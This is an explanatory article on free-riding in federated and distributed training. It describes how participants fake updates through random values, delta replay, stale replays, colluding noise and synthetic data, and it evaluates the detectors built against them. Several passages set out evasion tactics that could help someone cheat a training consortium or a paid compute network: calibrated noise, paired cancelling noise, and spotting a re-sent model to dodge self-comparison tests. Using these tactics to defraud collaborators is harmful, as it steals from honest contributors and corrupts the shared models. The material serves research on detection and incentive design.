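# Free-riding, replayed updates and false contribution claims in federated and distributed training

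## How shared training works and what a worker can falsely claim

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends back only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A central party combines the changes and sends out the updated model. Distributed training is a broader term for any training run that many machines share, including runs on public data.

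People and organisations that lend data or computers to a shared training run usually want the finished model or money in return. Whoever hands out the reward sees only what participants send in, not the training itself, so a participant can skip the training, send in something that resembles its result, and still be rewarded. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) first described this behaviour in federated learning and called it free-riding, a term from the study of public goods and peer-to-peer systems.

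A worker is a party that trains on its own machine and submits results. Papers on the subject call workers clients, peers, miners or nodes. The coordinator is the server or protocol that sends out the shared model and combines the workers' results.

### One round of federated averaging

Most federated systems build on federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed at Google for training on mobile phones. It runs in rounds, and one round goes like this:

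1. The coordinator picks some or all of the workers and sends each of them the current global model, $w_t$.
2. Each worker $k$ splits its $n_k$ training examples into batches and passes over them several times, nudging the model after every batch in the direction that reduces its errors. A worker with 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes takes 300 such steps.
3. The worker returns its trained model, $w_{t+1}^k$.
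4. The coordinator averages the returned models, weighting each by the worker's share of all the examples, and the next round begins.

With $K$ workers taking part and $n$ examples among them, the averaging step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

A worker's update is the model it returns minus the model it received, $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The new global model is the old one plus the weighted average of the updates.

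Each worker's weight depends on a number that the worker declares about itself. Suppose three hospitals declare 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, which gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the smallest hospital has no scans and sends the global model back unchanged, the model moves 90% as far in that round as it would have with only the other two hospitals. If the same hospital declares 10,000 scans, its weight rises to 0.53 and the model moves only 47% as far. Because a coordinator can't verify the counts, *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026), a paper from Fujitsu, weights every worker equally. That removes the gain from a false count, but a party that registers as two workers then counts twice.

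Nothing in the original federated learning design helps a coordinator assign credit. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store updates after use, and pointed out that averaging them does not require knowing who sent each one, so phones could submit them through an anonymising network such as Tor. This protects phone owners' privacy well, but it discards the evidence needed to decide later which workers earned their reward.

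### Two settings in which cheating pays

In cross-silo federated learning, a consortium of a few organisations, such as hospitals or banks, trains a model together, usually under contract. The reward is the finished model, which can have great commercial value when data is scarce and the model draws on several owners' data. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) gives breast-cancer prediction and drug discovery as examples. A company with nothing to contribute might join just to get the model. Partners that also sell the model's services can negotiate how to split the profits and write the split into a binding agreement, as *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) describes.

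A permissionless network is one that anyone can join without approval. Its workers are identified only by cryptographic keys and are paid for their work. Gauntlet, the payment scheme of one such network, pays for measured improvement in the model. Payment adds a motive to cheat, though unpaid projects also face sabotage. Lin and Zhang (2026) argue in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* that volunteer projects such as SETI@home give nobody a motive to cheat because they pay nothing, but they also mention that volunteer computing has long used spot checks against saboteurs. Payment also changes the cheat's goal. A consortium member that fakes its work still needs a good model at the end, while a paid worker only needs to pass the current round's check.

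### What a worker can fake

The false claims differ in what the worker fakes:

- An invented update. The worker sends numbers that no training produced. In the crudest version that Lin, Du and Liu tried, it fills the update with random values of about the right size. Fraboni and colleagues study a worker that returns the global model unchanged, and then one that adds a little noise to hide the fact.
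- A replay, meaning something derived from earlier rounds that the worker passes off as new. In delta replay it sends the difference between the last two global models, which is roughly everyone's average work from the round before.
- A copied update, taken from another worker in the current round. The copier has to see the other update in time, so this is mainly a danger where updates travel over a channel that all the workers can read.
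- An overstated dataset. Here the incentive depends on the reward. Fraboni and colleagues prove that the more examples free-riders declare, the more widely the final model can scatter around the one that honest workers would have produced. A free-rider that wants the model should therefore declare little, while a worker whose pay rises with its declared data should declare a lot. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a related trick, boosting, in which the free-rider changes its submitted weights so as to count for more in the global model and claim a larger part of the reward.
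- Sybil identities. One party registers as several workers, either to collect several rewards for one piece of work or to come back under a fresh name after a penalty.
- Less computation than claimed. The worker does train, but for fewer steps or on less data than it agreed to. The equivalent in paid inference (running a finished model for customers) is an operator that answers with a smaller, cheaper model than the one the customer requested, and Lin and Zhang cite research that documents such substitution in commercial services.

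A worker's reason for cheating affects which of these false claims it can make. *Assessing Anonymous and Selfish Free-rider Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) separates "anonymous" free-riders, which have neither data nor much computing power, from "selfish" ones, which have data but won't use it. A selfish free-rider can train when it expects scrutiny and fake the other rounds, while an anonymous one has to fake every round.

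### Free-riding and poisoning

In a poisoning attack, the attacker sends updates that lower the model's accuracy or plant behaviour the attacker has chosen. A free-rider in a consortium wants the model to work well, because the model is its reward for taking part.

Coordinators guard against poisoning largely by looking for outliers, which are updates that pull the model in an unusual direction. Fraboni and colleagues argue that these methods generally miss free-riders, who try not to disturb the model. Free-riders, unlike poisoners, also want the model to be useful, which supports the assumption in many detectors that most workers are honest. Nakamura assumes that free-riders make up fewer than half of the workers, because otherwise the model would hardly improve and they would be stealing something worthless. This argument is sound for a consortium. It is much weaker for a permissionless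 network, where one party can register many workers and a worker that cashes out every day has little reason to care whether the model becomes good.

Free-riders can still do damage unintentionally. Wang and colleagues tested a selfish free-rider, which trains on a public dataset in the first round and extrapolates from there, against RFFL, a defence that expels workers with a poor reputation score. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, RFFL expelled up to 61.67% of the honest workers. Wang and colleagues count this as a success for the attack, though it works against a free-rider that wants an accurate model.

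### How often a coordinator has to check

Bitcoin can pay strangers safely because its work is hard to do and easy to check. Lin and Zhang note that checking an AI model's answer, by contrast, takes about as much computation as producing it again. The same is true of checking a stretch of training by rerunning it. A coordinator that lacks the resources to check everything can check work at random and penalize workers caught cheating. A short calculation gives the rate of checking at which honesty becomes the better choice for a worker.

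Let $R$ be the reward for a round, $c$ the cost of doing the training, and $p$ the probability that the coordinator audits the round. A worker that fails an audit loses the reward and a further sum $S$, typically its stake, the money it deposited on joining. An audit catches a cheat with probability $d$ and wrongly condemns an honest worker with probability $f$. On average, then:

- an honest worker makes $R - c - pf(R+S)$;
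- a worker that skips the training makes $R - pd(R+S)$.

Honesty pays at least as well when

$$p\,(d-f)\,(R+S) \ge c$$

Suppose $R = 10$ and $c = 6$. With perfect audits ($d=1$, $f=0$) and no stake, the coordinator must audit 60% of rounds. A stake of 110 lowers the rate to 5%. If audits catch nine in ten cheats and condemn one in ten honest workers, the rate is 6.25% with that stake and 75% without one. In *Optimizing Fund Allocation for Game-based Verifiable Computation Outsourcing*, Liu, Ma and Zhang (2021) proved the perfect-audit version for cloud computing, where a customer sometimes pays a trusted third party to redo the job. They showed that an economically rational server stays honest if the audit probability is at least the cost of the work divided by the wage plus the deposit.

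At the minimum audit rate, false accusations cost an honest worker $cf/(d-f)$ per round on average, 0.75 in the example, regardless of the stake $S$. Raising the stake makes audits rarer and each mistaken verdict more expensive in exact proportion, so the two effects cancel. An honest worker stops making a profit once $f/d$ exceeds $1 - c/R$, here 0.4, however large the stake.

Lin and Zhang find the same kind of limit, but a much tighter one. They assume that honest workers will accept losing at most 1% of their income to false flags, and that cheating saves a worker as much as the whole payment. Under these assumptions, an audit that catches 90% of cheats must wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of honest jobs. If it flags 1%, no audit rate works, whatever the size of the network. The accuracy of the audit matters more than the size of the penalty.

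Withheld pay can serve as a worker's stake, so the worker need not deposit money in advance. In Lin and Zhang's scheme, the network withholds each payment for a week and confiscates all pending payments if the worker fails an audit. Busy workers have more pending pay to lose, so the network can audit a smaller share of their jobs. The minimum is about 0.16 audits per worker per day, whether the worker handles 200 jobs a day or 20,000. A new worker has no pending pay, so the network must audit nearly all its first jobs. This also applies to new Sybil identities, so a worker can't avoid audits by taking a new name.

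A worker may fake only part of its training. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) treats training as a series of stages, of which the checker recomputes a sample. In the example with the stake of 110 and perfect checks, a worker that fakes one stage in ten saves 0.6 instead of 6, and an audit that recomputes one stage at random catches it one time in ten. The required audit rate is therefore still 5%, but each audit costs a tenth as much.

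All this holds only for a worker that cannot predict the audits and that cheats to save money. The formula leaves out a poisoner's gain, so a stake sized to the cost of training may not deter one. The formula also fits consortia badly. Rerunning a hospital's training requires the hospital's data, which federated training is meant to keep private, so the coordinator must judge from the updates alone, with a lower $d$ and a higher $f$ than recomputation would give. The coordinator also cannot easily take back the reward, since every worker receives a new copy of the model each round. Under Nakamura's detector, even a flagged worker still receives the global model. It loses only its influence on the average, which a free-rider never wanted, so any real penalty has to come from the contract.

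### Does free-riding happen in real consortia?

Documented cases are hard to find. Lin, Du and Liu; Fraboni and colleagues; and Nakamura all argue that workers have a motive to cheat, then test their attacks or detectors on simulated workers. For evidence about actual consortia, Nakamura cites *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* by Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), who interviewed 21 people between May and September 2025. The interviewees came from data-owning organisations, companies that supply the software, and research groups. Most worked in healthcare or finance, and the sample leaned towards the United States. Eleven described systems that were already running.

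Members have a motive to free-ride. Interviewees worried that partners would not benefit equally, and Kuo and colleagues report that the members with the least or poorest data often gain the most from the shared model. A member that trains honestly on poor data is not a free-rider, though its partners may resent it just as much. Technical checks are mostly absent. Every interviewee said that their projects relied on established relationships and legal contracts, which set out the training protocol, the data each member should bring, and penalties for violations. Kuo and colleagues say that contracts give the injured party a way to retaliate but add no defence against an attack. Members mostly avoid the fairness problem by teaming up with organisations of similar size. Only one interviewee had seen anyone estimate members' contributions in a real deployment, where a group of academics did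 so on a system separate from the consortium's own network.

The study contains no report of a partner faking its training. This is weak evidence about whether any did, because the published list of guiding questions covers trust, unequal benefit and recognition for one's contribution, but not whether a partner had ever submitted false work. A consortium that never checks would also seldom find out.

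Some of the interviews suggest that classic free-riding, done to save on computing, is rare in these projects. Models and datasets tend to be small. One researcher spoke of dozens to low hundreds of records per institution, too few for the computing to be a burden. Members were more concerned about engineering labour, legal approval and the risk of giving away data that sets them apart from competitors. If that is typical, a reluctant hospital or bank has little to gain by inventing an update. It would more plausibly train as agreed but leave out its best data, and the update it sent would still be genuine.

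## Faking an update from the global model alone

A worker that has no data, or won't spend computing power on its data, must fake its update from the global model that the coordinator sends to every worker each round. In 2019, Lin and colleagues studied how convincing these fakes could be and whether the coordinator could detect them. A year later, Fraboni and colleagues studied how the fakes affect the final model. Much of the later work on free-riding builds on these two papers.

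### Random updates and delta replay

Lin and colleagues study a narrow case in which free-riders fake every round and act independently. The coordinator keeps no history, so it has to judge each round from that round's updates alone. Lin and colleagues also exclude free-riders that train on an unrelated dataset, because a coordinator with test data could catch them by measuring the accuracy of the models they return.

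An update full of zeros is the crudest fake, and any coordinator would notice it. Lin and colleagues' random attack instead draws a number between $-R$ and $R$ for each parameter:

$$\Delta_t \sim U(-R, R)$$

The free-rider needs an $R$ that makes its numbers about as large as those in honest updates. It can guess one if it has trained similar models before, but the resulting update still doesn't point in a useful direction.

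Delta replay, which submits the difference between the last two global models, exploits the fact that training tends to keep moving the same way from one round to the next:

$$\Delta_t = w_t - w_{t-1}$$

Suppose the model has a single parameter, and the coordinator sends out 1.00 in one round and 0.90 in the next. The free-rider sees that the group's average step was −0.10, repeats that step, and returns 0.80.

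The advanced version adds a little random noise to each parameter:

$$\Delta_t = w_t - w_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Without noise, two workers that replay the same difference send identical updates, which are easy to detect. Noise also hides the effect of averaging. An honest update contains a part that all workers share and a part specific to that worker's data, and averaging cancels much of the specific part. With 100 workers whose specific parts are independent, only about a tenth of the specific part is left. The numbers in a replayed update therefore vary less than those in an honest one, and the noise restores the missing variation. Lin and colleagues saw this smaller variation in replayed updates when they gave each honest worker images of only one or two digits.

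### The STD-DAGMM detector and its test

Lin and colleagues first tried an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. Unusual inputs should be harder to rebuild. But the method failed, and with $R = 0.0001$ the free-rider had the smallest rebuilding error of all 100 workers, probably because its tiny numbers were easy to memorise.

DAGMM, short for deep autoencoding Gaussian mixture model, did better. It combines the short code with measures of how much the rebuilt update differs from the original in distance and angle, then fits a mixture of bell curves to the result. Each update gets an energy score, which is high when the update fits the curves poorly. DAGMM caught the random attack even with $R = 0.001$, where the spread of the fake numbers matched that of honest updates after round 10.

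DAGMM missed delta replay early in training when the coordinator applied only a fraction, 0.3, of each averaged step. The replayed update pointed the right way but was much too small, and its standard deviation was clearly too low. Lin and colleagues therefore added the update's standard deviation to DAGMM's inputs and named the result STD-DAGMM. The standard deviation would not have been enough alone. When the coordinator applied the full step, the replayed update's standard deviation mostly overlapped with those of the other participants' updates for the first ten rounds, and DAGMM detected the replay from its other inputs.

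Lin and colleagues tested the detectors on MNIST with 100 workers training a two-layer network of close to 200,000 parameters. They ran the detectors at round 5, early in training, and at round 80, when the model had almost converged. With one free-rider among the 100 workers, STD-DAGMM separated it from the honest workers under all three attacks, including noisy replay with $\sigma = 0.001$, where the free-rider's DAGMM score fell among those of the honest workers.

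With 20 free-riders, all using noisy replay, any threshold that caught every free-rider also flagged honest workers. STD-DAGMM still ranked free-riders above honest workers more reliably than DAGMM did, but both detectors got worse as the share of free-riders grew. This is probably because the detector learns what is normal from the same updates it has to classify, so 20 similar fakes become part of the normal pattern.

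Random participation helped the detectors. Some systems let each worker join only a fraction of the rounds, which makes it harder to learn who took part. A replayer that joins one round in five sees global models that are five rounds apart, and the difference between them is much larger than the update from one round of training. With random participation, DAGMM and STD-DAGMM both caught all 20 plain replayers.

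STD-DAGMM did much worse when Nakamura later reran it with ten workers, one of which faked its updates from the third round on. The detector was unstable on MNIST and on Adult, a table of personal records used to predict income. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cheats and false accusations, was close to zero under some of the replay attacks. Nakamura had trained the detector on honest updates and then redistributed the data before the test, and he suggests that this shift explains part of the gap. The test is still fair, because a real consortium's data also shifts over time. Ten workers also supply very few examples for a detector that has to learn what a normal update looks like.

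### Returning the model unchanged

Fraboni and colleagues began with a worker that returns the global model unchanged. A coordinator can detect this because the difference between the model it sent and the one it got back is zero. The researchers studied this case anyway because it shows most clearly whether a free-rider in a consortium would get the good model it wants.

Suppose that training with the honest workers alone settles at some model $w^*$, meaning that honest workers who receive $w^*$ return, on average, $w^*$. If free-riders also return $w^*$ when they receive it, the average is still $w^*$. The free-riders therefore don't change where training settles, but they slow it down, because averaging in their unchanged copies makes each round's update smaller.

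How much they hold it back depends on their share of the total weight, $s$, which under federated averaging is the share of the data that they declare. If the honest workers alone would multiply the remaining error by $\rho$ each round, the error with free-riders shrinks by a factor of

$$(1-s)\,\rho + s$$

Suppose the honest workers halve the error each round, so $\rho = 0.5$. Without free-riders, they reduce it to 1% of its initial value in about 7 rounds. With a free-riding share of 50%, the per-round factor is 0.75 and the same reduction takes about 16 rounds. With a share of 90%, the factor is 0.95 and it takes about 90 rounds.

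Delta replay slows training less. If $h_t$ is the honest workers' average update, the global model moves by

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = (1-s)\,h_t + s\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

This is the formula for momentum, a standard technique in which each training step carries over part of the previous one. In the same example, with a replaying share of 10%, the error falls to 1% in 6 rounds, one fewer than honest workers need alone. With the same share of unchanged models, it takes 8. At 50%, replay needs 14 rounds, and at 90% it has no real advantage over unchanged models. Real training is more complicated than halving a single number, but the example shows why a check for falling accuracy is unlikely to expose a replayer.

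Fraboni and colleagues proved the convergence result for federated averaging and for FedProx, a variant that penalises workers for straying far from the global model. The proof assumes that each worker's error surface is roughly bowl-shaped near its best model and that the randomness of training follows a bell curve. They then extended the result to free-riders that add noise to the unchanged model to look like honest workers. Such a free-rider can set the size of the noise from the first change it sees in the global model, then reduce the noise as training goes on. If both this noise and the randomness in the honest workers' training die away, the final model is the one the honest workers would have reached on their own.

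Constant noise from a free-rider adds variance to the final model, and the added variance grows quickly with the declared share. In the halving example, noise of variance $\varphi^2$ from a single free-rider adds about $0.04\varphi^2$ if the free-rider declares a sixth of the data, $0.57\varphi^2$ if it declares half, and $8.3\varphi^2$ if it declares 90%. In Fraboni and colleagues' formula, the scatter grows with the declared share even when free-riders add no noise. That seems inconsistent with the averaging rule, since unchanged copies damp the honest workers' random variation along with their progress. In Fraboni and colleagues' own experiments, the spikes in the model's error were smaller with free-riders present. For a free-rider that adds no noise, the better reason to declare a small share is that a larger one slows training more.

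The experiments used five honest workers, joined by 1, 5 or 45 free-riders. Each free-rider declared as much data as the average honest worker, so together the free-riders claimed about a sixth, a half or nine tenths of the total data. The tasks were recognising digits in MNIST, classifying the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and predicting the next character in text from Shakespeare. For the Shakespeare task, Fraboni and colleagues trained the honest-only model from 30 different starting points to see how much the results varied by chance.

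Final accuracy stayed within that range of chance variation in every case, even with 45 free-riders. With five free-riders, the model's error on its training data, a more sensitive measure, fell slightly more slowly than in honest training. With 45, it was still well above the optimum when the planned rounds ran out. Accuracy held up only because the honest workers had reached their best accuracy early, and further training no longer raised it. On a task where accuracy keeps improving until the last round, the same 45 free-riders would probably do visible harm. *FRIDA* (2024), a paper on detecting free-riders, treats slower convergence as a harm to the honest participants, who have to pay for the extra rounds.

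In a later method by Wang and colleagues, the free-rider sends random noise in the first round. After that, it feeds the changes in the global model to Adam, a common training algorithm that keeps running averages of the direction and size of past steps, and submits the step that Adam predicts. On MNIST, this method kept the model's error curve closer to that of an all-honest run than Fraboni and colleagues' noise did. By Wang and colleagues' variance measure, the gap shrank by up to half.

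### Why outlier defences miss both attacks

Neither fake stands out from the group. An unchanged model is an update of zero, which doesn't change the average's direction. A replayed update points in the direction the group moved in the previous round. If the average step in that round was −0.10 and three honest workers now return −0.02, −0.08 and −0.17, the replayed −0.10 falls among them. A coordinator that discards the most extreme update would lose −0.17, which came from an honest worker, perhaps one with unusual and valuable data.

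A coordinator does better if it tests for the specific ways an update can be faked. It can check for zeros. It also has both of the global models used in a delta replay, so it can compute the replay itself and compare it with the submitted update. Noise makes the match less exact, and honest updates also somewhat resemble the previous average, so the coordinator still has to decide how close a match to treat as fake.

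In 2024 Hong, Feng and colleagues, in *Detecting Free-Riding Attack in Federated Learning Based on Gradient Backtracking*, avoided comparing workers with one another at all. Their argument was that outlier detection breaks down once there are many free-riders, because the fakes are then no longer outliers. The coordinator instead compares each worker with itself:

1. Early in training, the coordinator saves one global model and every worker's update to it.
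2. In a later round, chosen at random, it sends out the saved model again in place of the current one.
3. It measures the cosine similarity between each worker's two updates. This is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.
4. It flags every worker that scores below 0.1, throws away the updates from the test and resumes normal training.

An honest worker that receives the same saved model twice trains on the same data from the same starting point, so its two updates roughly agree. A worker that sends fresh random numbers each time scores near 0 for agreement. A delta replayer submits the model it receives minus the last one it saw, and its second update points in the opposite direction from its first. Suppose the saved model is 0.90, the global model before it was 1.00, and training has since reached 0.30. The replayer submits 0.90 − 1.00 =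 −0.10 in the early round and 0.90 − 0.30 = +0.60 when the saved model arrives again.

Hong and colleagues tested groups of 20 workers with up to 18 free-riders, and groups of 50 with up to 40. On MNIST with unevenly distributed data, their lowest detection rate was 99.43%, for 40 noisy replayers among 50 workers. They compared their method with Delta-DAGMM, which is also based on DAGMM. Delta-DAGMM detected none of the free-riders when 10 or 18 of the 20 workers returned the model unchanged. It also wrongly flagged about 12% of honest workers when the data was evenly distributed and there was only one free-rider.

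Unlike its predecessors, the method needs no honest majority, which is a clear advantage, but it relies on free-riders not reacting to the test. A worker that stores the global models it receives will notice when an old one is sent again, and it can then repeat its old update with a little noise. A worker that sends nearly the same update every round passes without noticing the repeat, because its updates from any two rounds nearly match.

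*FLET* (2026) also uses test tasks, but as a deterrent. It models the coordinator and workers as players in a game with incomplete information, and steers them towards an equilibrium that suppresses free-riding with modest overhead.

### Replaying one's own old updates

A worker that has trained at least once can resend that update in later rounds. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, a survey, lists three free-rider tactics: sending outdated parameters, sending random updates and sending no update at all. Replaying an update requires some data and one round of computing, so it suits Wang and colleagues' selfish free-riders rather than their anonymous ones.

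When a phone or hospital misses a round, several methods have the coordinator reuse that device's or hospital's last update. *FedSteer* (2026) describes this practice and explains that very old updates can harm training, so some coordinators give them less weight. A worker that gets paid for resending its own old update is charging for something the coordinator could have done itself.

This form of replay does more harm than delta replay or an unchanged model because the repeated step never shrinks. In the halving example, the error starts at 1 and a worker's first honest update is −0.5. If workers with 10% of the weight resend that update in every round, the model overshoots the target and settles 0.11 beyond it. The error dips below 1% in the fourth round, as the model passes the target, and then grows. If they have half the weight, the model settles 1.00 beyond the target, as far from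 it as when training began. A free-rider that wants the finished model would have to shrink its old update as training goes on or train again from time to time, but one paid by the round could ignore the error.

The coordinator can catch an exact repeat by keeping past updates, or short digital fingerprints of them, and looking for a match. Lin and colleagues assume it keeps nothing, in which case an exact repeat goes unnoticed. If the worker adds noise, the fingerprints no longer match and the coordinator has to judge similarity, which is harder because honest updates from the same worker are also similar. In Hong and colleagues' trials on MNIST, honest workers that trained twice on the same model mostly had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.6. A score near 1 is suspicious, but a careful free-rider can add enough noise to stay below it. How well this works in practice is uncertain, because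 Lin and colleagues, Hong and colleagues and Nakamura all tested replaying the global model's changes, not a worker's own updates.

### Replayers that collude

Noise only partly hides the fact that several replayers use the same method. If two workers each add independent noise as large as the replayed step, the cosine similarity between their updates is still about 0.5. With noise twice as large, it is 0.2. A coordinator can look for pairs or groups whose updates are more similar than independent training would explain. Xue, Zhong and colleagues (2025) based their defence on correlation analysis in *A correlation analysis-based federated learning framework for defending against collusion-free-riding attacks*.

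Two colluding replayers can agree on a random vector with the same norm as the replayed step. One adds it to the step and the other subtracts it. The similarity between their updates drops to about 0, so a search for overly similar pairs would miss them. The noise also cancels in the average, so it doesn't degrade the model they hope to receive.

Each of them still has a similarity of about 0.7 to the step they both replayed, which the coordinator knows exactly. Nakamura allows free-riders to coordinate their submissions. The detector, designed mainly for workers that train honestly at first and then stop, has the coordinator simulate the replay from its own past models. This simulation works against any number of replayers, but the rest of the method compares each worker with the typical one, so that part needs an honest majority.

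Colluding workers can also share a genuine update, with one worker training and the rest sending noisy copies of the result. Comparing these copies with past global models won't expose the collusion, because the update comes from new training. Copying is a more pressing problem in paid networks, where a worker may be able to copy a stranger's update without any agreement.

### Training on invented data

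Lin and colleagues ruled out free-riders that train on the wrong data because test data would expose them. Lee, Gong and Kang (2025), in *Deceptive Synthetic Updates*, tested free-riders whose data is only slightly wrong. The task was to recognise sleep stages from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The free-rider cuts each recording into pieces of 64 measurements and uses a publicly available forecasting model to predict the next 64 from each piece. It joins the predictions into an artificial recording, keeps the original sleep-stage label, and trains as the protocol requires.

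In each round, 10 of 100 workers trained an image-recognition network called ConvNeXt V2. With honest workers only, accuracy was 77.38%. With 30 free-riders, the relative change in accuracy ranged from a 0.7% loss to a 0.3% gain, depending on the forecasting model. With 70 free-riders, the relative loss was between 4.1% and 9.5%, and training took up to 39 rounds to stabilise instead of 17. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test with six training methods, the loss with 70 free-riders was between 6.1% and 17.1%. When all 100 workers were free-riders, accuracy under federated averaging fell from 80.71% to 27.93% with one forecasting model and to 35.97% with another.

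None of the six federated learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested includes a way to detect free-riders, so their results don't support the conclusion that the attack deceives current methods. The results show that the shared model tolerates the artificial updates, but not whether those updates contribute anything, because there was no comparison run in which the 30 honest workers trained without the 70 free-riders.

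The free-rider is also unusual because it owns real, labelled recordings and does the full training plus the forecasting. It only avoids exposing its data, which is a plausible motive for a hospital but not for a worker that has no data or wants to save on computing. Lin and colleagues' remedy may still work. A model trained only on artificial recordings did poorly on real ones, so a coordinator with its own test recordings could look for workers whose updates don't help. A coordinator without test data would see an update that came from real training steps, and none of the checks for zeros, random numbers or replays would apply to it.

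### Results on larger models

Lin and colleagues listed their reliance on MNIST and a two-layer network as a limitation. Hong and colleagues later tested a larger network, training ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Their self-comparison method caught every free-rider with no false accusations in every setting, including one where 40 of the 50 participants were free-riders. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 tests, its F1 score was 83 percentage points above Delta-DAGMM's. Self-comparison did better on ResNet-56 than on the much smaller MNIST model, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the number of parameters. With more parameters, two unrelated random directions are closer to perpendicular, so a fake update is less likely to resemble a genuine one by chance. Nakamura's detector also did worst on Adult, where the network was smallest, though uneven data contributed to that.

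Random values also do more harm to larger networks. Hong and colleagues varied the size of the random values that one free-rider among 20 submitted. The MNIST model tolerated values of up to 0.1. ResNet-56 clearly lost accuracy at 0.001, and the free-rider had to stay around 0.0001 to do no harm. A free-rider that wants a good model must therefore disguise itself with much smaller random values on the larger network. Delta replay avoids this limit because its values come from training.

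Detectors that have to learn from whole updates become less practical as models grow. Hong and colleagues point out that training an autoencoder on every round's parameters takes a lot of computing when the model is large. Comparing directions takes far less, roughly one multiplication per parameter for each comparison.

These networks are all small by 2026 standards. The only language model among them is Fraboni and colleagues' next-character predictor for Shakespeare, a two-layer network with 100 units. Directions plausibly separate even more cleanly in a model with billions of parameters, but a worker training such a model usually sends a heavily compressed update. Compression gives the coordinator fewer numbers to compare and, as Lin and colleagues noted in 2019, may also reduce how many the free-rider has to fake.

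## Detecting workers that stop training partway

Lin and colleagues designed their detectors for workers that never train. A selfish free-rider has data, so it can train honestly at first and then stop. Nakamura gives the example of several factories that train a shared model to predict machine failures. Each factory has useful records, but it may fear that its failure history will leak to a competitor, and it needs its computers for production. A factory that trains for the first few rounds looks like a good partner, and it can then skip training for the rest of the run.

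Nakamura tested WEF-defense, a detector that needs neither test data nor advance training on honest updates, against this switch. The detector failed badly, and he used the reasons for its failure to design a replacement, S2-WEF.

### Counting which weights move

*Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) bases weight evolving frequency (WEF) on the idea that a free-rider can imitate the result of training more easily than the steps that lead to it. Training on real data repeatedly changes some weights by a large amount and barely changes others. A free-rider sees only the group's model at the start of each round, not how any worker's weights changed during the round.

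Each worker therefore uploads a table of counts along with its update. The table covers the model's second-to-last layer, where changes have a strong effect on the final answer. It has one entry per weight, and every entry starts at zero. After each local step, which here means a pass over the worker's data, the worker computes the average size of the changes in that layer, $\alpha$. It then adds one to the entry of every weight that moved more than that:

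$$F_{jk} \leftarrow F_{jk} + 1 \quad \text{if} \quad |\Delta w_{jk}| > \alpha$$

Suppose the layer has four weights in a 2-by-2 grid, and the worker takes three local steps. The weights move by these amounts, ignoring direction:

| Local step | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
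| 3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| **Count** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | |

The worker uploads $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$. A second honest worker, with slightly different data, might upload $\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$.

A free-rider makes a single fake change, so it has no local steps to count. Chen and colleagues don't explain how it would fill in the table, so Nakamura has it enter the full count, here 3, for every weight that its fake change moves more than average, and 0 for the rest. If it invents random numbers, it might upload $\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$. If it returns the model unchanged, its table is all zeros.

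The coordinator compares the tables by straight-line distance, cosine similarity and average count. The two honest tables are 1.41 apart and have a similarity of 0.93. The random table is 5.10 away from each of them, with a similarity of 0.19. For each measure, the coordinator divides a worker's difference from the average worker by the total of all workers' differences. The three results add up to the worker's deviation score. The coordinator flags every worker whose score is within 0.05 of the highest score.

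If nine honest workers had identical tables and a free-rider had a different one, the free-rider would score 1.5 and each honest worker 0.17. The coordinator then averages the flagged workers' updates separately and sends those workers only the resulting model, so a free-rider gets back a model built entirely from fake updates.

Chen and colleagues tested ten workers on five datasets, with one, three, five or nine of them free-riding in every round. On MNIST with evenly divided data, a single free-rider using delta replay received a model with 98.05% accuracy under plain federated averaging. Under WEF-defense, the best model it received had 9.52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The defence identified random updates and noisy copies of the global model in the first round, and delta replay in the third. It made training 23.8% slower on average.

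The results with nine free-riders need more caution because Chen and colleagues judged the defence by the accuracy of the best model the free-riders obtained, which cannot distinguish a correct verdict from a reversed one. By the published formula, one honest worker among nine free-riders with identical tables scores 1.5, and the coordinator flags the honest worker. The free-riders still receive a model built from their own fakes, so the defence counts as successful by this measure. If the coordinator paid workers according to these verdicts, it would pay the nine free-riders and expel the only worker that trained.

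### Why the switch goes unnoticed

WEF-defense adds up each worker's tables over all the rounds so far. This helps detect a worker that never trains, because its differences from the others add up over rounds while chance differences between honest workers partly cancel. When a worker stops partway, its honest rounds stay in the total and make its later tables look less unusual.

Suppose a fake table lies three times as far from an honest table as two honest tables lie from each other, and that these differences add up across rounds. A worker that trains for two rounds and fakes every round after that is 1.7 times as far from the honest workers as they are from one another after the third round, and 2.6 times as far after the tenth. Adding up the tables therefore delays detection, but it can't explain why many free-riders on MNIST went undetected until the last of the 50 rounds.

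The other cause is the separate model for flagged workers. The coordinator flags everyone within 0.05 of the highest score, so it flags at least one worker even when all are honest. In the first two rounds of Nakamura's test, any flagged worker is honest because none stops training until round three. That worker receives a worse model, trains from a different starting point and uploads a table that differs even more from the others. The coordinator flags it again, and the running total preserves the difference. The workers that stop in round three then only have to look less unusual than the worker already flagged. Nakamura observed the same honest workers being flagged round after round, and he attributes this to the low-quality model they received.

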